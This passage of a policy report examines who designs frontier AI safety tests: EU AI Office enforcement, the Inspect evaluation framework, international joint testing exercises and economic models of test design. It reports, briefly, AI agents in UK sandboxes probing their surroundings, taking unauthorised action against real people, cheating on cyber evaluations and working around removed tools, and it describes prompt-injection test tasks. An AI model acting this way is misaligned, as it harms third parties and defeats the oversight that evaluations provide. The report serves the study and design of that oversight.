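The other lead contractors are harder to identify. The tender notice predates the awards, and FAR.AI says it will do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot but doesn't name the lead. The three contractors' announcements describe what they will deliver but include no tasks, scoring rules or thresholds. Some of this secrecy is deliberate, since the tender specifies private tools.

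The Commission may find it hard to keep a test private once it uses the results against a company. Under the implementing regulation, a provider facing a fine can ask to see the Commission's file. The provider must receive every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with the confidential parts removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts it has hired can normally see the file without redactions. The Commission's internal documents are exempt, and the Commission might argue that these include its test questions. The provider could reply that it can't defend itself against a score without knowing how the Commission obtained it.

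### Enforcement since August 2026

The Office began by sending providers formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described some of the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission mainly wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how much access companies give to external evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. Separately, it asked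 more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She confirmed that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models, but not all, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some companies.

The question about external evaluators bears most directly on who specifies the tests. An evaluator with weak access may be able to run only the tests that the provider's public interface allows. But the questions Virkkunen described concern how companies arrange their safety work. They don't include a request to run a particular test or meet a particular score.

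Companies must answer formal requests. If a company does not, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, Euractiv reports. The Office appears not to have used Article 92 yet, but according to Mätzler it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The Office is also working out who is fit to do the testing. The Code requires external evaluators to be qualified and independent, which leaves much open to interpretation. In July 2026, before its enforcement powers took effect, the Office presented a draft system for scoring evaluators on both criteria to experts from 19 organisations. In October it published a report on the discussion, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The participants were broadly positive but asked for clarifications, including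 on how to score financial and management independence. The Office describes the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

A scoring system would give officials a firmer basis for telling a provider that its chosen evaluator was unsuitable. It would have less effect on the tests themselves, which could still be the provider's own.

On 27 November the Commission published a *Call for participants* for an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation". Embedded evaluation gives independent evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They might see incident records and models the company uses only internally, and get advance notice of new training methods. They can follow up whatever looks worrying instead of working through a fixed list of tasks, and could also notice if the company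 ran a test but left it out of its report.

Many details are still open. The call asks whether access should be continuous or periodic, how evaluators could widen their investigation partway through, and who would settle disputes. It also asks what evaluators should be free to publish, on what grounds a provider could redact or delay their findings, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade them. The workshop could still have legal consequences. It is meant to establish the state of the art in embedded evaluation, and the Code requires signatories to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations. If the Office concludes that the state of the art includes embedded evaluators, it can ask a company that refuses them to justify the refusal.

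Embedded evaluators would be independent of both the company and the Commission. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

### A check on providers, or a test they must pass?

The Commission is acquiring its own tests, but that does not make them a common evaluation suite. Suppose the company in the invented example reports that its model solved 25% of 40 practice break-ins with one attempt at each, well below the company's 50% line. The Office then gets access to the model and gives it ten attempts at each of 60 private tasks, and the model solves 70% of them.

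EU law sets no pass mark for cyber offence, so the company has not failed an EU test. Officials could argue that the company broke Article 55, for instance because it allowed only one attempt in its testing when the criminal in its own scenario could have made ten. The 70% would then be evidence that the company had tested badly. Alternatively, officials could argue that the model poses a serious systemic risk however well the company tested it. They would then have to defend their own tasks and threshold, and the company would probably object that the tasks were too easy or unlike real attacks.

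With a common suite, this argument about the threshold would take place before anyone tested a model. Every covered provider's models would undergo the same tests at a set point, such as before release, and the provider would know in advance what result it needed. Under Article 92, by contrast, the Office decides whether to carry out an evaluation and on which model, and it must state its reasons. The evaluation may come after release.

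The difference could shrink over time. The Office has broad power to investigate systemic risk, and few companies make models with systemic risk. It could run the same private tests on every leading model, using the reference procedure its contractors are writing. Providers would then face a common test in practice and have strong reasons to find out what score worries the Office. If the Office wanted them to act on that score before release, it would have to publish the threshold, but it could keep the questions secret.

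Whether the AI Office could afford to do this depends on the kind of test. Running 100 automated cyber tasks ten times each would cost only around $10,000, based on the UK institute's average of about $10 per run with a large token budget. Uplift studies are much more demanding, and the budget for all CBRN work is €1.8 million over three years, divided among six organisations. That is unlikely to pay for an uplift study on every new model.

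Staff may be a tighter limit than money. The Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of whom work in its AI safety unit, mostly people with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Office does have some practical experience. In July 2025 it was one of three members of the international network of AI safety institutes to run the agent tests in a joint cybersecurity exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises a paper its staff co-wrote on how to learn enough from evaluations without overburdening companies.

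Martino Lena raises a different objection, which more staff and better access would not answer. She thinks the Office is enforcing the law using definitions "it has little power over", since providers still decide what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. In one of her examples, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and counted its refusal of a dangerous task as a success, assuming the model could have done the task if it had been willing. She considers this defensible, but points out that it is a decision about whether overestimating the model would be worse than underestimating it, and that OpenAI's report does not distinguish this decision from a technical detail.

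She proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points where a provider has to make this kind of judgement. Each provider would record what it decided at each point and why. Officials could then see, for example, that one company treats refusals differently from all the others, and ask it to explain. She doesn't want the Office to make these decisions itself, and thinks it is too much to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology moves so fast.

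Her criticism is accurate for most of what the Office does now. Officials who read a Model Report compare a company's results with tiers that the same company defined, and better-qualified evaluators may do the same. The criticism applies less well to an investigation of systemic risk under Article 92, where the Office can use its own scenarios, tasks and thresholds, and can demand changes if it finds a serious risk. But the Office has not yet shown that it will use that power, and a company preparing a release today has no official threshold to compare its own with.

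## What do the AI safety institutes share, and is it a common test?

Several governments were testing frontier models well before the AI Office gained its powers, and they have made many of their testing tools freely available. By February 2024, the UK institute had begun testing models before their release. That May, it made Inspect, its evaluation software, free for anyone to use and modify. In *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), the UK government predicted that this would "allow for a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world". Many testers now use Inspect, but they can still choose different tests or run the same test in ways that give different scores.

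### How Inspect works

An evaluation in Inspect has five main parts:

- The dataset lists the tasks, each with instructions for the model and usually a correct answer.
- The solver is the procedure that takes the model from the instructions to an answer. For a written question, this may be a single request. For a hacking task it is normally an agent, a loop in which the model chooses an action, a tool carries it out and the model reads the result.
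- The scorer marks the answer by matching text, running a program or asking a second model.
- The sandbox is an isolated computer environment in which the model's commands run, so that they can't damage other systems.
- The log records the messages, tool calls, settings and scores.

A tester writes these choices into a short file. The sketch below sets up some practice break-ins and leaves out the opening lines that load Inspect.

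```python
@task
def break_in():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("networks.json"),
        solver=react(tools=[bash(), python()]),
        scorer=includes(),
        sandbox="docker",
        epochs=Epochs(10, "max"),
        token_limit=2_500_000,
    )
```

The file `networks.json` holds the instructions for each break-in and the text hidden in each practice system. `react` is an agent included with Inspect that can run system commands and Python programs here. `includes` gives credit if the hidden text appears in the model's answer. Docker is common software for running programs in isolation. The last two settings give the model ten attempts at each task, count the best one and cap each attempt at 2.5 million tokens.

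Anyone who has the file, the tasks and the same model can repeat the test and should get a similar result. But a second tester could change the 10 to a 1, delete `python()` and lower the token limit, and Inspect would also run that version. In the invented case of the 40 break-ins, changing the number of attempts alone reversed the verdict.

Real results vary in the same way. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which government testers gave a model ten attempts at each of 79 hacking tasks. On 45 of the tasks, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. A tester who counts any success as a pass would therefore score the model 57 percentage points higher than one who requires success on every attempt, even if both read the same log. When the testers took away the Python tool, the model often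 found another way to run Python, but its token use on these tasks rose about 120-fold. A tester with a small token budget would have cut many of those attempts short.

The sandbox matters more as models get better at hacking. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name, the identity of a human operator and a partial timeline of its research. Later that year it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. The institute has since changed its test environment's security.

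### Ready-made tests and the Engineering Playbook

Testers using Inspect can write their own tasks or use Inspect Evals, a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests that anyone can run on any model. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, these tests cover coding, agent tasks, reasoning, knowledge, behaviour and the understanding of images and other media. Most have little to do with severe harm. Because the tests are public, their questions may also be in models' training data.

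The institute's Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026, covers the equipment around the tests in five layers. "Evaluate" is the software for writing and running tests, and "Isolate" matches the strength of the sandbox to the risk of the work. "Connect" manages requests to the companies that host the models, so that an organisation can audit the requests and control their cost. "Run" is the platform that researchers work on, with its data and computing power, and "Scale" is for hosting the largest open models on supercomputers. An organisation can take one layer or copy the whole design, which the institute describes as "building their own AISI".

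Both experienced evaluators and newcomers have adopted Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own software after a three-month trial because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR has built a cloud platform on top of Inspect. Other government institutions use Inspect and its sandboxing tools, and more than 240 people have contributed code.

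The shared code and log format make it much easier for teams to check each other's work and catch undeserved successes. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which a score alone would not show.

An evaluator who chooses Inspect still has to decide which of the 200 tests matter for a given threat, how hard to try to elicit the model's abilities, and what score is dangerous. Two companies could both run Inspect Evals and publish complete logs without having any test in common. Even if they chose the same test, they couldn't learn from the software whether a score of 30% was alarming.

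### What the institutes keep private

The institutes hold back some of their tests for dangerous capabilities. Canada's institute explained why in a 2026 essay, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. It recommends being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but withholding sensitive details such as CBRN or cyber datasets and techniques for breaking a model's safeguards.

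One reason is to prevent misuse, since a detailed set of questions and answers on making a pathogen would partly serve as instructions. The other is to keep the tasks out of later models' training data.

Several governments have therefore built separate private collections of tests. The UK institute tests models on two custom-built simulated networks, and France has an internal cyber benchmark. The European Commission is paying for tools that it will keep private. In the US, the taskforce that tests models for national security risks has not disclosed which benchmarks it plans to use, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026).

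Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the tasks measure the threat, or whether two governments' private tests agree. Governments can still share tests with each other in confidence. France, for example, contributed its internal cyber benchmark to a joint exercise in 2025, and the UK institute ran it.

### The international network

The group that carried out that exercise was founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The US member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),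 the successor to the US AI Safety Institute.

The network has published three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later ones up to October 2026.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Other named participants | None | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, US | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
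| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models in each part |
| General tests | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages | Fraud and leaks of private data in nine languages |
| Cyber tests | None | Cybench and a French internal benchmark | Cybench and Intercode |

Cyber offence is the only one of the four main risk areas in the EU's Code of Practice that appears in the table. None of the exercises tested, for instance, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The network used the exercises mainly to learn how to test models jointly.

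#### November 2024: the same test, different scores

The three leading institutes ran the same public benchmarks on the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They used two evaluation frameworks, Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that at least two of the benchmarks were probably saturated, which mattered little because the aim was to compare methods.

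| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, % correct | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension, score out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The difference on the maths problems came from a technical fault. All three institutes had asked the model to reason step by step and had shown it eight worked examples, and Singapore and the US had used the same eight. They shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the difference to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's reply and how long a reply it allowed. Once they had fixed this, Singapore's result rose by more than six points.

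On reading comprehension, the UK and Singapore gave the model basic instructions, while the US asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt. The US score was more than nine points higher than the UK's. Each approach is reasonable for some purpose, since the UK's score is a better measure of what an ordinary user would get, and the US's of what the model can do.

Shared code can remove the first kind of discrepancy, because everyone agrees that a reply cut off halfway is a mistake. Even with flawless software, the second kind would remain until someone with authority over all three institutes decided how much effort to put into the prompts.

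The US also ran the test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, so the institutes concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

#### February 2025: who counts as a reliable judge?

In the second exercise, the network tested whether models handled harmful requests as safely in other languages as in English. Its members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers about 85% of the time on average and the other about 74%. Results in most other languages were slightly worse than in English.

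Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin to see how much the computing set-up affected the results. However, the network measured disagreement over the marking most closely. A third model marked the answers, and then people in each country did too. The model's marks differed from theirs on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on almost 19% in Japanese. Often the model accepted an answer because it began with a warning, even though it went on to give harmful information.

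People also had to decide what was harmful. Canada's annotators checked the answers in Cantonese, including those to a prompt meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the request was harmless there. A common test of behaviour may therefore need different correct answers in different countries. This matters less when testing whether a model can break into a computer, since the hidden text is the same everywhere.

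The cyber part came closer to a common procedure. Before it began, the members agreed on the prompts and settings, including ten attempts at each task and a limit of 100 messages. The UK then used Inspect to test Mistral Large. It ran 800 attempts in English and Korean on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks, and 130,000 attempts on the French benchmark. Japan used the Cybench data to compare results in Japanese and English.

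The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says the shared settings and software saved time that members might otherwise have spent reconciling their results. It gives no cyber scores and warns against treating either part of the exercise as evidence that a model is unsafe or fit for release.

#### July 2025: which choices mattered most

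The third exercise tested agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes it as the largest the network had run. In the part on fraud and data leaks, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each language. Some were explicit requests to do something criminal. Others were innocent requests, but a file or web page the model had to read contained hidden malicious instructions.

The better model behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average and the other in about 23%. These figures come from a single run on a small set of tasks, so they are only a rough guide. Automatic marking worked less well than it had for ordinary conversations. Depending on the language, one marking model disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%, and both were usually more lenient.

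In the cyber part, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two openly available models on Cybench and on Intercode, the 79 hacking tasks mentioned earlier. They started from the same settings and changed one at a time.

The choice of tasks had by far the largest effect on the scores. In one comparison under identical settings, the stronger model succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, while the weaker model succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%. Whoever chose the benchmark therefore had much more influence over the score than whoever chose the model.

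Most other settings mattered less than the testers had expected. In a statistical analysis, rewording the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected only one model. On Intercode, that model's average score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. Seah and colleagues call it Model E in their analysis but Model F in their summary, so anyone reusing the finding should check the underlying results.

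Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. But the UK institute's tests in 2026 showed that newer models can make good use of much larger budgets. If the network had made 2.5 million tokens the standard in 2025, tests run to that standard would now understate what the best models can do.

The exercise also showed that a test's mistakes carry over to everyone who uses it. The instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that the sandbox couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. Signs of such problems appeared in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's, although a more capable model might have worked around many of them. The testers found these faults by reading the logs,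 and they recommend checking that every task is solvable before relying on a score.

#### Who designed the exercises

Adan and colleagues recorded what each institute did in all three exercises. Singapore and the UK led parts of every exercise and ran models each time. Canada and Kenya have no documented runs.

Kenya's case shows that an institute can write tasks for a test without controlling it. Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them, and the scoring and analysis followed Singapore's framework. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran the cyber tests but has no recorded part in designing them. Adan and colleagues caution that the published reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members'. They also can't tell whether an institute chose a smaller role or had no alternative.

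The US did not take part in the third exercise, although the testers used a version of Cybench that CAISI had prepared. The US has stayed in the network and hosted its December 2025 meeting. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, said that the centre would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement. To adopt a binding common test, the ten members would have to agree on more than technical matters.

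### Joint tests by the UK and the US

The UK and the US have a closer arrangement with each other. In April 2024 they agreed to test models jointly and to share research and access to models. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic before its release and announced the results in November 2024. They announced their results for OpenAI's o1 in December.

The US and UK institutes evaluated o1 jointly but used different tests. The US institute used 40 public hacking challenges. o1 solved 45% of them, and the best of the earlier models it was compared with solved 35%. The UK institute used 47 challenges, some public and some private. Of those at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 46%.

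o1 was ten points ahead in the American results and ten points behind in the British ones. The figures are compatible because the British one covers a single level of difficulty and the two sets of tasks differed. But a policymaker who had seen only one of them could have misjudged whether o1 was better at hacking than its predecessors. Running both tests gave a fuller picture than either would have alone, which is an argument for keeping some variety in testing.

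The two governments still work together. In July 2026 they published a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

### The voluntary testing agreements

The institutes need agreements with developers to test unreleased models, because outsiders otherwise have no access to them. In the UK and the US, these agreements are voluntary.

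The UK institute is a research organisation inside a government department, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025, expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind that December and announced a new one with Microsoft in May 2026. The Microsoft agreement covers tests of high-risk capabilities and of safeguards, as well as research on how society can withstand the effects of AI. The institute says its access allows it to "support" companies' decisions about safety but, as techUK pointed out, it can't make those decisions.

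CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on advanced models that had not yet been released. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Specialists from the departments of defence, energy and homeland security, and from other parts of government, can take part through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National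 Security).

The US government has not published the terms of the agreements, so it isn't clear whether developers have any formal say over the tests. In practice, the institutes seem to choose most of the tasks themselves. The UK institute uses its own simulated networks, and the US and UK institutes tested o1 on different sets of challenges. CAISI compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models using nine public benchmarks and PortBench, an internal test of moving software from one programming language to another.

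Developers control other parts of the specification by deciding which version of the model to hand over, when and for how long. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the UK institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an adequate period.

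A short deadline limits which tests an institute can run. With five days, it can run automated tasks it has already built, but it can't recruit volunteers for an uplift study or write new tasks for an unexpected ability. Charnock and colleagues add that outside testers often see only a model's outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning, and not its internal workings. They think testers would miss fewer dangerous abilities if they had longer and deeper access. Such access would also take up developers' staff time and raise the risk of leaks, though they expect that safeguards from other industries could address most of these problems.

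Neither institute has announced a score at which a developer must hold back a model. An institute can tell a company that it is worried about a model, and the company may well listen, since it signed up voluntarily and has a reputation to protect. But the company can also disagree and release the model.

### How close is this to a common suite?

The institutes have already built much of what they would need for a common suite, in which every covered model would have to take the same tests. An institute could put the tasks, number of attempts, tools and token limit into an Inspect file, share it confidentially with the others and let each of them run it in its own sandbox. The cyber part of the February 2025 exercise worked roughly this way, but one institute ran all the main tests on a single publicly available model, and nobody set a threshold.

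The UK institute's cyber tests are probably the nearest thing to a common test. The institute has run the same kinds of tasks on many leading models, so it can compare companies and track progress over time. It reported, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. In July 2026 it also estimated that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of mostly six to ten months in its 2025 measurements. Companies' own reports could hardly support such comparisons, because each company uses its own tasks and settings.

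These tests still fall well short of a common suite. They belong to one government and cover only one of the four main risk areas in this much detail. The procedure has also changed, because the institute raised its token budgets as it learned how much they matter. That was scientifically right, but it makes older and newer scores harder to compare.

The network doesn't appear to be moving towards a mandatory test. Since the third exercise, it has mainly produced written guidance for outside evaluators, and it plans more, particularly on agents. Agreement on good practice may lead the members to choose more similar tests over time, but the network still couldn't compel a developer to submit its models to them. A company can decline to sign an agreement with AISI or CAISI, and one that does sign can still release a model that does alarmingly well on their tests.

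## What does economic theory predict when the tested party designs the test?

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) presents economists' standard model of a party that wants approval and chooses the test on which approval depends. In the model, the party can gain a great deal from choosing the test, even though the approver is rational, sees the test's design and learns the true result.

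In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, while a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report everything he finds. A perfectly accurate investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The investigation that wins him the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent. These innocent people make up 30% of all defendants, so an incriminated defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, half of them wrongly. She knows this, but she has no other evidence.

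When the judge acquits, she is certain that the defendant is innocent. When she convicts, the evidence is just strong enough to justify it, because stronger evidence would have meant fewer convictions for the prosecutor. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this pattern holds under fairly general conditions.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of new AI models are safe and 30% are dangerous, and that neither the provider nor the regulator knows which are which. The regulator gains 1 by approving a safe model, loses 9 by approving a dangerous one and gets 0 by refusing. If a model is safe with probability *p*, approval is worth *p* − 9(1 − *p*) on average, so the regulator approves only when it is at least 90% sure the model is safe. Without a test it is only 70% sure, so it refuses every model. With a perfect test it would approve only the models that pass, meaning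 those in which the evaluation finds no dangerous capability, and would gain 0.7 on average.

A provider that designs the test will want to pass every safe model and as many dangerous ones as the regulator will tolerate. When a share *q* of dangerous models pass, a model that passes is safe with probability 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3*q*). This equals 0.9 when *q* is 25.9%. The regulator then approves 77.8% of all models, and one in ten of those is dangerous. The regulator gains 0.7 from the safe models and loses the same amount from the dangerous ones, so on average it does no better than refusing every model. This happens even though the provider reports truthfully and the test catches about three-quarters of the dangerous models.

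A provider can produce such a test by weakening an accurate one, for instance by allowing one attempt per task instead of ten, as in the earlier case of the 40 practice break-ins. Weak elicitation rarely makes a safe model fail, but it lets some dangerous ones pass. This is roughly the design the theory predicts.

Now suppose a public body sets a common test for every provider. The test doesn't fit any model perfectly, so it passes 95% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. The regulator's average gain is 0.7 × 0.95 − 9 × 0.3 × 0.10, or 0.395.

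Providers can learn what is in a common test and train their models to pass it without removing the dangerous ability. Each extra percentage point in the share of dangerous models that pass lowers the regulator's average payoff by 0.027. If that share exceeds 24.6%, a pass no longer justifies approval, and a regulator that realises this will go back to refusing everyone, including the providers of safe models. If it doesn't realise this and keeps approving models that pass, it may do worse than with no test. It would lose 0.415 on average if 40% of dangerous models passed.

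An honest provider could design a better test than the common one, because it can fit the prompts, tools and tasks to its own model. If its tailored test passes 98% of safe models and 2% of dangerous ones, the regulator gains 0.632.

The regulator could also let providers design the tests but accept only those that catch at least 90% of dangerous models. A self-interested provider would then pass every safe model and exactly 10% of the dangerous ones. The gain would be 0.43, slightly more than the common test achieves at the same catch rate, because a provider has an incentive to pass safe models.

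| Test | Safe models that pass | Dangerous models that pass | Share of all models approved | Regulator's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0% | 0 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0.7 |
| Provider's self-interested design | 100% | 25.9% | 77.8% | 0 |
| Common test | 95% | 10% | 69.5% | 0.395 |
| Common test after training to the test | 95% | 24.6% | 73.9% | 0 |
| Provider's honest tailored test | 98% | 2% | 69.2% | 0.632 |
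| Provider's self-interested design, 90% catch rate required | 100% | 10% | 73% | 0.43 |

Whether provider choice works better than a common test depends on how many providers are honest and how much gaming weakens the common test. With no gaming, more than 62.5% of providers (0.395 / 0.632) would have to design honest tests for provider choice to be better. If gaming had raised the common test's pass rate for dangerous models to 20%, it would be enough for about 20% of providers to design honest tests.

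### How the result changes with stakes, trust and motive

If approving a dangerous model caused a loss of 99 instead of 9, which may be more realistic for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, the regulator would have to be 99% sure a model was safe before approving it. A self-interested provider could then get only 2.4% of dangerous models approved, though the regulator would still gain nothing on average. The common test would become useless, because a model that passes it is only 95.7% likely to be safe. The honest tailored test would still have a small value (0.092). High stakes therefore force providers to test more accurately, but only if the regulator is able and willing to refuse a model.

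Trust has the opposite effect. If 95% of models were safe, the regulator in the original example would approve them without a test. The provider's best choice would then be a test that reveals nothing, since evidence could only lower its chance of approval.

The example assumes that the provider wants approval even for a dangerous model. Real companies have reputations to protect and may face lawsuits, and many of their staff care about safety. But in the example, a moderate concern for safety doesn't change the test. Suppose the provider gains 1 from each approval and loses 0.5 if the approved model proves dangerous. It still gains 0.5 overall from each dangerous model that is approved, so it designs the same test. It switches to an accurate test only when it expects to lose more from a dangerous release than it gains from approval. Stronger liability might therefore have little effect on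 test design below that threshold and a large effect above it.

### Who checks the catch rate?

*The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) analyses persuasion when the law sets a minimum for how informative a test must be. A minimum matters only if it is stricter than the test the provider would choose anyway. In the worked example, requiring a catch rate of 70% would change nothing, because the provider's preferred test already catches 74.1% of dangerous models. Requiring 95% would raise the regulator's gain to 0.565, if tests that good exist.

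Someone also has to verify the catch rate, most directly by trying the test on models known to be dangerous. If the test caught 29 out of 29, the regulator could be 95% confident that the true rate was at least 90%, because a worse test would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all (0.9^29 is about 4.7%). But a regulator would probably struggle to find 29 independent dangerous models. Researchers could deliberately train models to have a dangerous ability and hide it, but these might be easier to catch than models that became dangerous by accident.

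### What if testing is expensive?

In the worked example, tests cost nothing and take no time. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies an applicant that pays for research bit by bit and can stop at any time. It compares three ways of dividing power between the applicant and the regulator, and illustrates them with the history of US drug approval.

In the early twentieth century, drug companies largely decided when to start selling a drug, and doctors and patients judged it on whatever evidence there was. Congress strengthened the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1938, after Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing a toxic solvent, killed some 106 people. The agency gradually gained the power to demand more evidence. Congress changed the law again in 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects. The agency can now commit to a standard before the research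 starts.

If research is free and instant, an applicant that controls it gets the same result as the prosecutor. The regulator approves every good product, but also too many harmful ones. The applicant can keep researching until the evidence reaches the regulator's minimum and then stop, so it doesn't have to design a lenient test in advance. An AI company that stopped eliciting dangerous abilities once its model looked safe enough would get much the same result. A regulator that commits to a standard in advance does far better, because it can demand full information.

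Costs and delays largely reverse this ranking. The applicant pays for all the research, so it abandons some good products too early, and even sooner when the standard is demanding. The regulator ignores the applicant's benefit from approval, so it tends to set the standard too high. Henry and Ottaviani find that when costs are high enough, society does better with the applicant in control.

Their result supports provider choice more strongly for some AI tests than for others. An automated question set costs little compared with the value of a frontier model, so the case in which research is free is probably a good approximation. But a rule requiring a human uplift study for every minor model could keep some safe models off the market. The result also assumes that the applicant's gains count as much as the regulator's, so it will be less persuasive to someone who thinks a company's profits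 should count for little against a risk of mass death.

One finding is that, whatever research costs, both the regulator and the applicant do better if the regulator fixes its standard in advance than if it can keep asking for more. A regulator that can always ask for more sets a higher standard, and the applicant responds by abandoning research sooner. This is an argument for the AI Office to announce beforehand what results would worry it, even if it leaves the tests to providers.

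### Hidden results and private knowledge

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the party choosing the test can't hide or distort the result. They consider this reasonable where the law requires disclosure, or where researchers must register a study before collecting data, as in drug trials. The Code of Practice's duty to report all relevant evaluation results serves a similar purpose.

Selective reporting can quickly make a test worthless. Suppose a provider runs three versions of the common test, each with different questions, and reports only one that its model passed. If the versions' errors are independent, a dangerous model has a 27.1% chance (1 − 0.9^3) of passing at least one. Almost every safe model will pass one too. A regulator that takes the report at face value now loses slightly by approving. In practice the versions would tend to miss the same dangerous models, so the provider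 would probably need more than three to make the test worthless.

Hiding results works only against a regulator that doesn't anticipate it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that if the approver is rational, a party can never gain more by concealing or distorting evidence than by choosing the test and reporting honestly. A suspicious regulator will treat missing results as bad news, but to notice that they are missing, it needs to know which tests the company ran.

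The economic model also assumes that the provider knows no more than the regulator about whether its AI model is dangerous. In reality, the provider usually knows more, and it may know which tests would reveal the danger. *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) studies a related problem in which only the applicant knows which tests are possible and can keep some of them secret.

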